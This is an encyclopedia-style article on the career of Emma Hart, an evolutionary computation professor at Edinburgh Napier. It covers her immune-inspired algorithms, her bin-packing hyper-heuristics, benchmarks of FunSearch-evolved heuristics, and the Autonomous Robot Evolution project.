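# Emma Hart: career and research in evolutionary computation

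## Education, posts and honours

Emma Hart is a professor at Edinburgh Napier University in Scotland, where she has worked since about 2000. Her field is evolutionary computation, a branch of AI that uses variation and selection, as in biology, to search for good designs for things such as delivery schedules, rules for packing boxes or robots. For seven years she edited *Evolutionary Computation*, one of the field's main journals. Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 120* (2025), a podcast episode with Hart as the guest, describes how her algorithms evolve both a robot's design and its control system to suit a particular job.

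### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each one a score, called its fitness, for how well it does the task. The better candidates become parents. The program makes new candidates by joining pieces of two parents (recombination) and by making small random changes (mutation). These children replace the weaker members of the population, and the process repeats, often for hundreds of generations.

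A small example shows all the steps. A van can carry 10 kg, and there are five parcels to choose from.

| Parcel | Weight | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 kg | £3 |
| B | 3 kg | £4 |
| C | 4 kg | £8 |
| D | 5 kg | £8 |
| E | 1 kg | £2 |

Each possible load is a string of five digits, one per parcel in order, with 1 for "take it" and 0 for "leave it". The fitness of a load is its total value in pounds, or zero if it weighs more than 10 kg. The program starts with four random loads.

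| Load | Parcels | Weight | Fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00101 | C, E | 5 kg | 10 |
| 01010 | B, D | 8 kg | 12 |
| 11001 | A, B, E | 6 kg | 9 |
| 10110 | A, C, D | 11 kg | 0 |

Selection picks the two best loads, 01010 and 00101. Recombination cuts both strings after the third digit and swaps the ends, which gives 00110 and 01001. The load 00110 holds parcels C and D, weighs 9 kg and scores 16, better than either parent. The load 01001 holds B and E and scores only 6. Mutation then flips a digit at random. If it flips the last digit of 00110, the result is 00111, which holds parcels C, D and E, weighs exactly 10 kg and scores 18. Replacing the two rejected loads with the two children then raises the population's average fitness from 7.75 to 11.5.

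18 is the best score among all 32 possible loads. A real run is much more wasteful than this. Most mutations do harm and selection discards the results, and the final answer is not guaranteed to be the best one. Exact methods would do better on a problem as simple as five parcels and a weight limit. Evolutionary search is more useful when the only way to score a candidate is to try it, in a simulation or on a physical machine, because the search needs only the score.

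### From chemistry to a chair at Napier

Hart studied chemistry before computing. Her CV, which accompanies a student project description by her Napier colleague Thomson (2025), lists a first-class chemistry degree from Oxford in 1990 and an MSc with distinction from the University of Edinburgh in 1995. The CV gives the MSc subject as knowledge-based systems, while her staff page, Edinburgh Napier University's *Emma Hart*, gives it as artificial intelligence. These are very likely the same degree, since knowledge-based systems (programs that reason from stored facts and rules) were a large part of AI at the time.

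She stayed on at Edinburgh as a research associate from 1996 to 2000. Peter Ross supervised her PhD, which examined the immune system as a source of ideas for computing. She received the doctorate in 2002, when she was already a lecturer at Napier.

Hart probably started at Napier in 2000, the year given on the staff page and in Edinburgh Napier University's *New intake includes outstanding academic and artistic minds* (2022), which announced her election to Scotland's national academy. Her CV gives 2001, but it also ends her Edinburgh post in 2000. Napier made her a reader, the rank just below professor, in 2006 and a professor in 2008. An older biography at The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by academics, gives the full name of her chair as Natural Computation. She still had that title in December 2018, when Edinburgh Napier University's *Prof Emma Hart gives interview*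 (2018) publicised a video interview with her.

According to her CV, her publications had more than 5,900 citations by 2025, and her h-index was 35, meaning that 35 of them had at least 35 citations each.

### Research groups

Hart leads Napier's Nature-Inspired Intelligent Systems group. The staff page mentions the group in the same sentence as her promotion in 2008, but it's unclear whether the group goes back that far. It existed by May 2023, when Edinburgh Napier University (2023), in a document for prospective visitors, described it as one of two groups in its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics.

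That document lists five staff who could host a visitor, and their interests give a fair idea of what the group does:

- Hart works on optimisers that "keep learning" from the problems they solve, and on evolving robot bodies together with their controllers.
- Kevin Sim, who did his PhD at Napier, works on hyper-heuristics, methods that choose or build quick problem-solving rules instead of attacking a problem directly.
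- Léni Le Goff came from the Sorbonne in 2019 to work on the Autonomous Robot Evolution project and later became a lecturer.
- Neil Urquhart plans deliveries, often with carbon emissions as one of the things to minimise.
- Kehinde Babaagba evolves new samples of malicious software as training data for detectors.

The group has 3D printers for making the robots that its algorithms design, a small laboratory for robot swarms, and access to experimental space at the nearby National Robotarium.

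Older sources list Hart under a different unit, the Centre for Algorithms, Visualisation and Evolving Systems. Hall (2016) tagged both Hart and the centre in the blog post *Edinburgh Napier School of Computing research day January 8th 2016*. Edinburgh Napier University filed its news of staff papers at a 2017 conference under the centre, and listed Hart, Sim and Urquhart among the people. There are online claims that Hart directed the centre, but these are unconfirmed, and neither Hall nor the university gives her that title. The same three people later appear in the Nature-Inspired Intelligent Systems group, so the university may have reorganised them under a new name. This is inferred from the membership lists, and the date of any change is unclear.

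*Machines designing Machines*, the announcement of a 2026 talk, lists Hart as Associate Dean for Research and Innovation in Napier's School of Computing, Engineering and the Built Environment. This is a management role covering research across the whole school. Neither her staff page nor her 2025 CV includes the post, which suggests that it is fairly recent.

### Editing *Evolutionary Computation*

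An editor-in-chief decides what a journal publishes. The job is mostly rejecting unsuitable submissions, sending the rest to associate editors who find expert reviewers, and making the final decision after the reviews are in. The editor usually also has a large influence on who sits on the editorial board, and therefore on the standards used to judge submissions.

MIT Press has published *Evolutionary Computation* since 1993. The journal covers the main families of evolutionary algorithm, including genetic algorithms, which in their classic form work on strings of digits, and genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. Hart had already served the journal as an associate editor.

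Hart almost certainly became editor-in-chief in January 2017, although her biography at The Conversation gives January 2016. Edinburgh Napier University's notice, *Prof Emma Hart interview with MIT Press on her new Editor-in-Chief role* (2017), appeared that February, within seven weeks of the change. It reported that she had taken over at New Year from Hans-Georg Beyer, who had held the job since 2010. Her CV and staff page agree with the notice.

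The end date of her term is also slightly unclear. Universiteit Leiden's *Thomas Bäck and Hao Wang new Editors in chief* (2023) gives 1 November 2023 as the start date for her two successors, both Leiden researchers, while Hart's CV lists her term as running until December 2023. A two-month handover would explain the overlap.

### Service to the field

Much of Hart's service has been to SIGEVO, the special interest group for evolutionary computation within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the international society for computer scientists. SIGEVO runs GECCO, a large annual research conference in the field. Her CV lists her as an elected member of SIGEVO's executive committee from 2016 to 2021. The group's list of office-holders, *Officers*, shows her as treasurer from 2021 to 2023 and as vice-chair from 2023, with her current term running until 2027. The biography with her 2026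 talk lists her as an elected member only until 2023, which can't be right if she is still vice-chair. The same sentence covers her editorship, which did end in 2023, so the writer may have confused the two end dates.

In 2016 she was general chair of Parallel Problem Solving from Nature (PPSN), a biennial conference. Its subject is what SPECIES's *PPSN 2016* calls natural computing, which takes ideas from biological, physical, chemical or social systems. Edinburgh Napier organised the 2016 conference, which ran in Edinburgh from 17 to 21 September. The proceedings, *Parallel Problem Solving from Nature* (Handl, Hart and colleagues, 2016), contain 93 of the 224 papers submitted. Hart had chaired a smaller international conference on artificial immune systems at Napier in 2010, and she chaired EvoApps, a conference on applications of evolutionary computation, in 2025.

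Hart has also been appointed twice to help assess research for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the periodic exercise in which expert panels grade the research of UK universities and funding bodies use the grades to allocate public money. Hall (2018), a professor at Edinburgh Napier University, announced Hart's place on the computer science and informatics sub-panel for the 2021 exercise in *Appointments to Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021 panels #REF2021*, and noted that Napier's School of Computing had two professors on REF sub-panels that year. The university's *REF 2029 panel announcement* names Hart as a member of the same sub-panel for the next round.

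She has also co-led the AI theme of SICSA, an alliance of Scottish computer science departments, for two years, and sat on the steering committee for Scotland's AI strategy.

### Honours

Hart's staff page lists a Leverhulme Research Fellowship without a date. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, awards these fellowships competitively to established academics so that they can spend time on a particular project. The list of awards in her CV does not include it.

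Hart has won several prizes for individual pieces of work. The best known is probably a bronze award for predicting wind damage to forests, won at the 2018 Humies, a competition for evolutionary computation that matches or beats human performance.

In March 2022 the Royal Society of Edinburgh, Scotland's national academy, elected Hart a Fellow. She was one of 80 new Fellows that year, joining about 1,700 existing ones. The academy also draws Fellows from business, the arts and public service, so election recognises general distinction in Scottish life and isn't specific to computing. According to the biography accompanying her 2026 talk, she was elected for her contributions to computational intelligence, a broad term that covers evolutionary algorithms and other methods inspired by nature. In the university's announcement, she said she looked forward to working with the academy on public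 engagement with science.

Hart received the honour closest to her own field, SIGEVO's Outstanding Contribution Award, in July 2023 at the GECCO conference in Lisbon, as Edinburgh Napier University's *Outstanding Contribution to Evolutionary Computation (EC)* (2023) reported. SIGEVO gives the award for distinctive contributions over at least 15 years. It normally honours no more than two people a year, but lifted the limit for the award's first year and named 19. They included several of the field's founders, such as John Koza, who developed genetic programming, and Hans-Paul Schwefel, one of the inventors of evolution strategies.

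The award's criteria count editing, running conferences, teaching and holding office alongside technical work, and give extra weight to contributions that benefit SIGEVO itself. Hart had done a great deal of this work. She was still editor-in-chief of *Evolutionary Computation* at the time of the ceremony, as BCAM's *2023 SIGEVO Outstanding Contribution Award* (2023) reported, and had just spent two years as SIGEVO's treasurer. The award is good evidence that her colleagues highly valued her contribution as a whole, but it doesn't single out any one result. Her 2025 CV lists no later honour.

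## Immune-inspired computing and optimisers that keep learning

In her doctoral thesis, *Immunology as a Metaphor for Computational Information Processing: Fact or Fiction?*, Hart (2002) asked whether the immune system was useful to computing. Computer scientists had already borrowed from brains, evolution and ant colonies, and had begun work on artificial immune systems after a 1986 paper by J.D. Farmer and colleagues. Hart wanted to know whether the immune system offered anything the other analogies didn't, and for which problems.

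Hart cautiously concluded that immune ideas might give programs features that established methods lack, for scheduling and for clustering data that keep changing, as long as programmers take inspiration from the biology rather than copy it faithfully. The evidence for this is uneven. Her scheduling programs had serious weaknesses, and her clustering program did much better, though only on artificial data.

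### What she borrowed

Hart drew on the adaptive part of the immune system, which learns from infections. White blood cells called B cells release antibodies, molecules that bind to an antigen (a piece of an invader) when their shapes fit. The fit doesn't have to be exact, so one antibody can bind to several related antigens. In a process called clonal selection, cells that bind well multiply and their copies mutate, so some copies bind even better. A few survive as memory cells and speed up the response to a second infection. The body can make a huge variety of antibodies from few genes because it builds each antibody by joining segments from several gene libraries.

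In 1973, Jerne proposed a rival theory in which antibodies also recognise one another, forming a self-sustaining network that preserves a memory of an antigen after it has gone. Hart thought computer scientists could use both theories without settling which was right.

### Immune systems for factory schedules

Factories seemed a natural place to start because machines break down and materials arrive late, so getting a good enough new schedule quickly matters more than getting a perfect one. Hart used a standard test problem with 15 jobs, each needing time on five machines, for a total of 75 operations.

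In her first program, an antigen was a scenario, meaning a list of the dates when jobs arrive and fall due. An antibody was a recipe for a schedule, written as a string of 75 job numbers. A 4 in the string meant "take the next unscheduled operation of job 4 and put it in the first place where it fits". The program scored a recipe by how late the latest job finished.

The program stored these recipes as pieces in five libraries of five pieces each. Taking one piece from each library gave 5⁵ = 3,125 possible recipes. An evolutionary algorithm improved whole sets of libraries by testing them on a range of scenarios. When a new scenario came up, the program used a simple form of clonal selection. It assembled 1,000 recipes, picked the best, made 1,000 mutated copies of it and kept the best copy.

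The response needed at most 2,000 trial schedules, against 20,000 for a specialised genetic algorithm that started from scratch each time. With one of the better settings, the immune program did at least as well as the genetic algorithm in eight of ten scenarios when few arrival dates had changed, in four of ten when about half had changed, and in only three of the ten scenarios used to evolve the libraries. Evolving the libraries at Hart's settings takes about 1.2 million trial schedules, so with a saving of 18,000 per scenario, it takes about 67 scenarios to make up for that initial computation.

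She then tried a program that remembered past schedules. It looked for short patterns that recurred in the order of jobs on a machine, with wildcards for the positions that varied. For example, the sequences 132598746, 132985746 and 132894746 all match the pattern 132\*\*\*746. The best run found 58 useful patterns, while an exhaustive search listed 423.

Joining the patterns into full schedules was much harder. Given the first nine of a machine's 15 jobs, the program exactly rebuilt 80% of the old schedules. Given six jobs, it rebuilt 10%, and for new scenarios it never reproduced the target schedule. A different schedule might have been just as good, but Hart didn't measure that.

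Hart blamed the recombination step. Joining segments almost at random works in a body because between 10 million and 100 million different antibodies are circulating at once, and no computer could match that. A factory also faces far fewer situations than the 10¹² or more antigens that might invade a body. At this point in the thesis she called the case for artificial immune systems "far from emphatic", and she looked for a larger problem that changed more.

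### Immune systems for changing data

Clustering means sorting records into groups of similar items without knowing the groups in advance. A credit card company might cluster purchases and treat one that fits no group as possible fraud. In Hart's version, each record is an antigen, and an antibody is a typical record that represents a group.

Her better program combined this with a sparse distributed memory, a type of computer memory in which a few storage locations each respond to any input that is similar enough. Every record and antibody is a string of 0s and 1s. The program works as follows:

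1. It compares each record with every antibody and binds it to the closest one, and also to any other that is nearly as close.
2. For each digit of each antibody, it works out the average difference from the records bound to it.
3. If the average difference is more than 0.5 in either direction, it flips the digit with a probability equal to that difference.
4. It repeats the process. If no antibody has moved for ten rounds, it adds a new one at random, and it deletes antibodies that bind to very little.

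Suppose an antibody 1100 has bound at full strength to the records 1110, 1110 and 1100. Its third digit differs from theirs by 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.67, so the program changes it to 1 with a probability of 67%. In this way, antibodies drift towards the middle of their groups without an overall fitness score to direct them.

Hart tested the program on artificial strings, mostly 64 digits long. It recalled the records more accurately than a competing evolutionary method, and with far less computation. When she built the data from two patterns, it settled on an average of 2.3 antibodies. With eight patterns it used about ten, which may be reasonable because random digits can create extra groups. It also coped well when new records replaced old ones in the same group, recovering in 34 rounds on average even when she replaced every record in a group. Entirely new groups were much harder,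 and when five of ten groups changed at once, some runs hadn't recovered after 2,000 rounds.

The program had almost all the immune features on a checklist that Hart took from earlier work, including self-regulation, which her scheduling programs lacked. This doesn't prove that drawing on the immune system was necessary, because much of the design came from growing neural gas, an existing clustering method that adds and removes points as data change. Hart left a direct comparison with that method for later. Her abstract says that the models' success "confirms the utility of the metaphor", which is a stronger claim than her results support.

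### "Was it worth it?"

A few years later Hart applied a similar test to the whole field of artificial immune systems. In *Application areas of AIS*, an article that began as a 2005 conference paper, Hart and Timmis (2008) reviewed a decade of work and asked whether it had been worth the effort. They found plenty of successful applications, but few that solved a hard real-world problem and few in serious industrial use. Evolutionary algorithms were doing much better, with 38 papers on real-world applications at the 2004 GECCO conference alone. Hart and Timmis admitted that the comparison was slightly unfair, since evolutionary computation was an older field.

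Hart and Timmis also disagreed with a colleague, Garrett, about what should count as success. Garrett had proposed judging an immune algorithm by whether it contained new components and whether it was better or faster than others on shared tests. Hart and Timmis replied that the test problems might be easy, and that no algorithm can be best on every possible problem. In their view, an immune algorithm had to do something that other methods couldn't, a standard few methods in computing would meet.

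They advised starting from the problem and asking which immune mechanisms suit it. They also wanted more theory and more accurate borrowing from immunology. They envisaged future applications that would have a body of some kind, keep their internal state stable and go on learning for as long as they ran. Hart later took up this idea of continuous learning in her work on optimisation.

### Bin packing and hyper-heuristics

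Much of that work concerns bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible. Suppose each bin holds 10, and items of size 4, 4, 6 and 6 arrive in that order. A simple heuristic called first fit puts each item in the first bin with room. Both 4s go into the first bin, and each 6 then needs a bin of its own, for a total of three. If the items are sorted from largest to smallest beforehand, first fit pairs each 6 with a 4 and uses only two bins.

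Sorting requires knowing all the items in advance. In the online version of the problem, each item must be packed before the next one arrives. A common heuristic is best fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it.

Different heuristics suit different sets of items, and a hyper-heuristic tries to exploit this. By 2002 Hart had worked with Peter Ross and others on a system of rules for bin packing, in which each rule matched a state of the problem and specified the heuristic to use next. A system like this normally stops learning once it has been trained on a set of problems, so someone has to train it again if the problems change.

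Sim, Hart and Paechter (2015), in *A Lifelong Learning Hyper-heuristic Method for Bin Packing*, built a system that doesn't stop. It keeps a network of heuristics and sample problems, and repeats four steps:

1. It generates new heuristics by joining small components into programs. One component, for example, puts the largest remaining item that fits into the current bin.
2. It samples problems from the stream that it has to solve.
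3. It runs the heuristics on the problems and strengthens a heuristic that beats all the others on at least one problem. It also strengthens that problem.
4. It weakens everything else, and removes whatever becomes too weak.

A made-up example shows how this works. The numbers are bins used, so lower is better.

| Heuristic | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 15 | 9 |
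| B | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| C | 11 | 13 | 9 |

Heuristic A is the only winner on problem 1 and B is the only winner on problem 2, so both heuristics and both problems stay. C gradually disappears because it never beats both of the others on the same problem, even though its average is better than A's (11 bins against 11.3). Problem 3 also disappears because it doesn't help to tell the heuristics apart.

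The remaining heuristics and problems form the system's memory. The heuristics are few and have different strengths, and the problems show why each one is worth keeping. For a new problem, the system can try the stored heuristics and use the best result. If the stream of problems changes, the system can add useful new heuristics without a restart. The design is similar to Jerne's network, in which the members sustain one another.

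Sim, Hart and Paechter tested it on 1,370 problems from the literature and 3,968 new ones. They reported that it found very good solutions across these collections and adapted to changing problems better than earlier approaches. This comes closer to what Hart and Timmis had asked for, because learning over a lifetime is central to the design. But the survival rule makes sense without immunology, so it is debatable whether only an immune system could have inspired the design.

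### Heuristics from language models

Large language models offered a new way to generate heuristics. In December 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues published FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes variations on a program, an evaluator scores them, and the better ones go back to the model as examples. They reported that it had found better heuristics for online bin packing. In 2024 Liu and colleagues published Evolution of Heuristics, which evolves a verbal description of each idea together with its code.

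Hart and two Napier colleagues questioned this testing in *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025). They pointed out that the developers had mostly tried their heuristics on the kind of data used to evolve them, sometimes on only five problems of each type. They compared five of these heuristics, three from FunSearch and two from Liu's group, with five simple ones, including first fit and best fit, on 6,064 problems from 12 collections.

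Best fit came first overall, and it had or tied for the lowest average number of excess bins on 10 of the 12 collections. In a typical collection, it won or tied on 92% of the problems, while the highest figure for an evolved heuristic was 50%. One FunSearch heuristic was a close second overall on excess bins, and two other evolved heuristics were the best on one collection each.

The most extreme result came from a FunSearch heuristic evolved on item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that resembles many real workloads. On large Weibull problems, it used 0.37% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 4.00% for best fit. Across the 12 collections, it used 113% more than the minimum, compared with about 6% for best fit. Sim and colleagues found that adjusting the constants in the evolved code made little difference.

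To find each heuristic's strengths, they also evolved 100 problems on which it beat all the others. They found no such problems for one of the simple heuristics, which left nine to compare. These results were more favourable to the language models. On problems that other heuristics had won, two FunSearch heuristics came within 1% of the winner 28% and 20% of the time, compared with 12% for best fit. This is probably because all these problems used item sizes between 20 and 100, the range on which the two heuristics had evolved. They seem to cope well with new problems inside that range and less well outside it.

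The benchmark is strong evidence against using these heuristics as general replacements for best fit, but weaker evidence against the method, since the search wasn't set up to find general heuristics. A fairer test would evolve heuristics on varied data. A specialised heuristic can still be worth having if a company always packs the same kind of items. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for a FunSearch experiment, which a large user could afford.

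### What was in the evolved code

Herrmann and Pallez (2025) independently studied a related question, whether these heuristics contain ideas that people can understand and reuse. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (first released in October 2025, revised in June 2026), they analysed three of the same five heuristics.

The easiest was the FunSearch heuristic that had ranked second in the benchmark. It packs items of size 20 to 100 into bins that hold 150. The code is a long list of conditions, but most of them never affect the result. In effect, it puts an item in a bin if this leaves 7 or less, and otherwise looks for a bin where more than 21 would remain. If a bin has 50 free and an item of size 38 arrives, packing it there would leave 12, which is too small for any future item. It is better to use another bin and keep the 50 for an item that fits more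 tightly. This only helps if plenty of items are still to come, and best fit did better with fewer than 90 items.

The Weibull heuristic was much harder to understand. Its code subtracts one bin's score from the next bin's, for no obvious reason. Herrmann and Pallez had to run experiments to discover that it also avoids awkward gaps, with a threshold of about 20 that appears nowhere in the code. They concluded that being able to read the program had barely helped, contrary to the FunSearch team's claim that its programs tend to be interpretable.

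Herrmann and Pallez then wrote their own heuristic with two thresholds, one for a tight fit and one for the smallest gap worth leaving. After tuning, it used 0.71% fewer bins on average than the first FunSearch heuristic on that heuristic's own type of data, and 0.12% fewer than the Weibull one. The tuning took minutes on a laptop, while FunSearch had needed millions of calls to a language model. The new heuristic also worked on several other distributions, though they chose new thresholds for each one.

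Herrmann and Pallez confirmed the finding of Sim and colleagues that the evolved heuristics generalise poorly, and argued that bin packing doesn't support FunSearch's claim to mathematical discovery. Nobody seems to have studied these exact versions of the problem before, so beating best fit on them may not have been difficult. This is persuasive, but their simple heuristic came from studying the evolved ones. They acknowledge that knowing a better solution existed may have helped them, and that the FunSearch team had envisaged researchers learning from a program's suggestions. Both studies also examine heuristics from 2023 and 2024, and FunSearch used a model from Google's old PaLM 2 family, so the studies provide little evidence about what current models could do.

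### Predicting wind damage

Hart has also used evolution to improve predictions of which trees a storm would damage, so that forest managers could reduce their losses. This work won the bronze Humies award in 2018. Hart, Sim, Gardiner and Kamimura described the method in a 2017 conference paper, which used records of individual trees from two forests in south-west France.

They used genetic programming to combine the original measurements into new formulas. The program ranked each formula by how well it separated damaged from undamaged trees, using a measure that still works when one group is much larger than the other. A second stage picked a small set of formulas and gave them to a random forest, a standard method that combines the votes of many decision trees. The predictions were significantly more accurate than both those from the original measurements and previously published results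 for these forests. The final set contained only evolved formulas, and the measurements in them gave foresters some indication of what puts a tree at risk.

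## The Autonomous Robot Evolution project

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project (ARE) tried to develop a facility that could design, build, test and breed robots with little human help. Scoring a physical robot takes hours because it has to be built first, whereas a computer can score a packing heuristic or a formula for wind damage in moments.

Hart (2020) explained in *Robots creating robots* that evolving robots could help when engineers know little about a place, such as the inside of a nuclear reactor or the surface of another planet, and can't easily tell whether a robot needs wheels, legs or grippers there. Evolution could try many bodies and keep what works. The University of York's project page, *Autonomous Robot Evolution*, describes the intended breakthrough as a facility that reproduces robots and evolves a colony of them in real time to do tasks chosen by users.

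### Partners and Hart's role

The four partners were the University of York, Edinburgh Napier University, the University of the West of England in Bristol and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public body, funded the work. Edinburgh Napier University's *Autonomous Robot Evolution* gives dates of August 2018 to December 2022 and a value of £366,412, which is probably Napier's share and not the total. Communications of the ACM puts the launch at the end of 2018, but the team had held its first meeting by July that year.

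Alan Winfield, the investigator in Bristol, described that meeting in Robohub's *Autonomous robot evolution* (2018). He named five investigators: Andy Tyrrell and Jon Timmis at York, Hart at Napier, Guszti Eiben in Amsterdam, and himself. Digital Trends lists Sunderland as a fifth university, probably because Timmis later moved there.

Hart was one of these five investigators. York's record for *The ARE Robot Fabricator* (2019), an early paper from the team, lists Tyrrell as principal investigator, and no grant or project page lists Hart as leader of the whole project. Napier led one of the five work packages, the "ecosystem manager", which was to control how real and simulated robots mated. Hart was the only Napier investigator Winfield named, so she presumably led that part.

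### From genome to robot

A robot in ARE starts as a digital genome, which is a small network. To decode it, the program divides the available space into a grid of cubes and feeds the network the coordinates of each cube. One output determines whether the cube contains plastic, and others determine whether to attach a part there, such as a wheel or a sensor.

The program then checks whether the result can be made. It removes loose pieces of plastic and any overhangs that the printer can't handle, and it discards robots that lack sensors or motors.

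Designs that pass can go to RoboFab, short for Robot Fabricator, a production unit that combines 3D printers with a robot arm. Angus, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Practical hardware for evolvable robots*, with Hart among the eleven authors, describe how it builds a robot:

1. A printer makes the plastic skeleton.
2. The arm pushes in the "head", which holds a small computer and a battery. It then uses the head as a handle to pull the skeleton off the printer.
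3. The arm clips on ready-made parts called organs. These include wheels, sensors, leg joints and castors.
4. It pulls a coiled cable out of each powered organ and plugs it into the head. The plugs are ordinary headphone plugs, which fit at any rotation and tolerate slightly poor aim.
5. The finished robot receives its controller wirelessly.

Printing and assembly took about four hours per robot, according to an article by Hart that ZME Science (2022) quoted.

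After this "birth", the robot practises, performs a test task and receives a fitness score. The program picks parents from the better robots, then recombines and mutates their genomes to make the next child. In the original plan, robots would learn in a nursery and take their test in a mock nuclear plant.

### Why a newborn robot has to learn

Eiben (2021) explained in *Real-World Robot Evolution* why the practice stage is essential. Even if each parent's controller suits its body, recombination shuffles bodies and controllers, so the child's controller may not suit the child's body. If a child gains a leg that neither parent had, for example, nothing in its inherited controller can move that leg properly. In Eiben's scheme, a robot can't reproduce until it has had time to learn and has passed a test.

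Learning is also much faster than building. Eiben assumed 12 hours to make a robot, 10 seconds to install a controller and one minute to test it. At that rate, trying 1,000 robots takes about 501 days, while trying 1,000 controllers in one robot takes less than a day. Even with Hart's figure of four hours per robot, the 1,000 robots would take more than five months.

To speed up learning, Le Goff, Buchanan, Hart and others introduced an archive of learned controllers in 2022. The archive has one slot for each combination of wheels, legs and sensors. A new robot with two wheels, one leg and three sensors starts from the best controller that any earlier robot with those parts has learned, even if the two robots are unrelated. If the slot is empty, the new robot starts from random settings. After learning, its controller goes into the slot if it beats the one already there.

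The parts have to match because the controller is a neural network that takes inputs from the sensors and sends outputs to the motors. The project used networks with six hidden neurons whose outputs also feed back into the hidden layer. A standard network of this kind with two inputs and two outputs needs 12 + 36 + 12 = 60 connection weights, not counting some constants. A third motor raises that to 66, so the old list of weights no longer fits.

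Matching the number of parts doesn't guarantee a good controller. A robot with both wheels on one side has to drive them differently from a robot with a wheel on each side, but both would use the same slot. The archive therefore gives a robot a better starting controller, which still has to be refined through learning.

Luo, Miras and colleagues in Eiben's Amsterdam group, working without Hart, measured in simulation how much a good start can help (*Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, 2023). They evolved populations of 50 robots made of blocks and hinges, which had to visit a series of target points. In one version, children inherited what their parents had learned, and in the other, only what their parents had been born with. After 30 generations, fitness was about 25% higher in the first version, which had matched the second version's final level around generation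 14. Its robots' bodies also lost variety faster, which could be a handicap if the environment changed.

This method passes controllers from parent to child, while the ARE archive shares them across the whole population. The experiment supports the general idea of reusing learned controllers, but it doesn't test the archive.

### An experiment on how to run the population

Le Goff, Buchanan and Hart (2024), in *An Investigation of the Factors Influencing Evolutionary Dynamics in the Joint Evolution*, studied a different part of the process: when to replace robots, which to remove and which to breed. They worked entirely in simulation, although they designed the robots so that the project could build them.

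Each robot had 60 seconds to explore a tiled arena, visiting as many tiles as possible. Its fitness was the fraction of all 64 tiles that it visited. Because 16 tiles were out of reach, the highest possible score was 0.75.

The population held 25 robots. Each one began learning with 10 versions of its controller and had about 200 trials in which to improve. At first the learning algorithm rewarded only novelty, so a controller scored well if it took the robot to different tiles from those the other controllers reached. After each round, the weight on novelty fell by 0.05 and the weight on the task rose. This encouraged a robot to try several ways of moving before it settled on one. If learning stalled, the algorithm started again with twice as many controllers.

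Le Goff and colleagues varied three choices:

- **Timing:** wait for all 25 robots to finish learning, or update the population as soon as one finishes.
- **Removal:** discard the oldest robot or the one with the lowest score.
- **Parents:** choose them for their score or for having an unusual body.

They tested five of the eight possible combinations. The baseline was the project's earlier algorithm, which waited for all the robots before updating, removed the oldest and bred the highest scorers. The best robots came from updating without waiting, removing the worst and breeding the highest scorers. Removing the worst beat removing the oldest in every variant, although Gupta and colleagues had argued for removing the oldest to preserve variety.

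This evidence is useful for deciding how to run such a system, but it comes from one task in one simulator. Updating immediately might have a larger advantage with physical robots, because waiting for a slow learner would leave expensive equipment idle.

### Real and simulated parents

Simulation is fast, but robots often behave differently once built, a problem known as the reality gap. If a simulator gives tyres too much grip, for example, evolution will favour robots that climb a simulated ramp but slip on a real one. The problem can grow over generations, because selection rewards any design that benefits from the error.

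The project's approach was to run two populations at once, one physical and one simulated, and treat them as a single species. A robot in one population doesn't need a copy in the other. Both populations use the same type of genome, so a physical robot and a simulated one can have a child, which the system can build physically, in simulation, or both.

The simulated population would try far more designs and pass the promising ones to the physical population. The physical population would supply genes that have worked in the real world, and its test results could be used to correct the simulator. This should narrow the reality gap but can't close it completely, because a simulated parent can still pass on a feature that depends on an error in the simulator, and the system won't detect this until it has built and tested a descendant.

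It's unclear whether the team ever ran this combined system in full. After the grant had ended, Angus and colleagues still called it the project's "ultimate goal".

### What the hardware ruled out

Angus and colleagues also found that many robots that evolve easily in a simulator can't be built, or fail as soon as they draw power. Better simulation wouldn't solve this problem.

The printer's plate was 28 cm square and the base for the head took up about 13 cm of it, leaving only roughly 7.5 cm on each side for evolution to use. Printing on a flat plate also gave every robot a flat underside, so evolution couldn't change the part of the body that matters most for getting over obstacles. The team also required a ring of plastic around the head so that there would always be somewhere to attach organs. Together, these constraints produced many flat, ring-shaped robots.

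Electrical power was an even bigger problem. In tests, once a robot drew about 3.5 amps, the battery voltage fell below the 5 volts that the electronics needed. After the computer took its share, the remaining current could run only two leg joints at full power. A regulator that boosts low voltages raised the limit to around 10 amps, although other components limited the organs to a total of 8 amps.

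Voltage loss in the cables also limited legs to two joints. Each cable had a resistance of about 1 ohm, so it lost about 1 volt for every amp it carried, and the design could tolerate a loss of 2 volts. The far joint's current passes through both cables. If the near joint draws 1 amp and the far joint 0.5, the first cable carries 1.5 amps and the second 0.5, for a total loss of 2 volts, which is the most the design allowed.

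The team could either discard or repair designs that broke these rules. Discarding them ended many family lines and reduced the variety in the population. Repairing them preserved more variety but weakened the link between genome and body, so a small mutation might change nothing or change the body drastically. This made it hard to improve a good robot gradually.

Evolution still found some clever designs. One robot had a wedge-shaped body that slid around the corners of obstacles, so it didn't need to sense them. Another had two wheels on one side and four castors on the other, and drove straight because the castors caught in the gaps between floor tiles. The second design would probably fail on a smooth floor, which shows how closely evolved robots can depend on where they are tested.

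### How far the project met Eiben's obstacles

Eiben described the main practical obstacles in 2021, while the project was still running. The project made progress on several of them, but only some of the evidence comes from hardware, and the rest comes from simulation.

| Obstacle | What the project did | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building each new robot without human help | RoboFab printed and assembled robots from digital designs | Hardware |
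| Wasting resources on unworkable designs | Checked, discarded or repaired designs before printing, with some loss of variety | Software, using limits from the hardware |
| Fitting a controller to a new body | Added learning and an archive of controllers | Mainly simulation |
| Evolving fast enough to be practical | Planned to breed real robots with simulated ones | Still a goal in 2023 |
| Making robots capable of useful work | Added sensors and controllers that respond to them, but tested simple tasks | Both |

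Automatic assembly is the project's clearest success. Eiben had called building a working robot from a genome the toughest technical challenge, and RoboFab could do it for a limited range of bodies. Eiben also stressed the need for a central fabricator that people could switch off.

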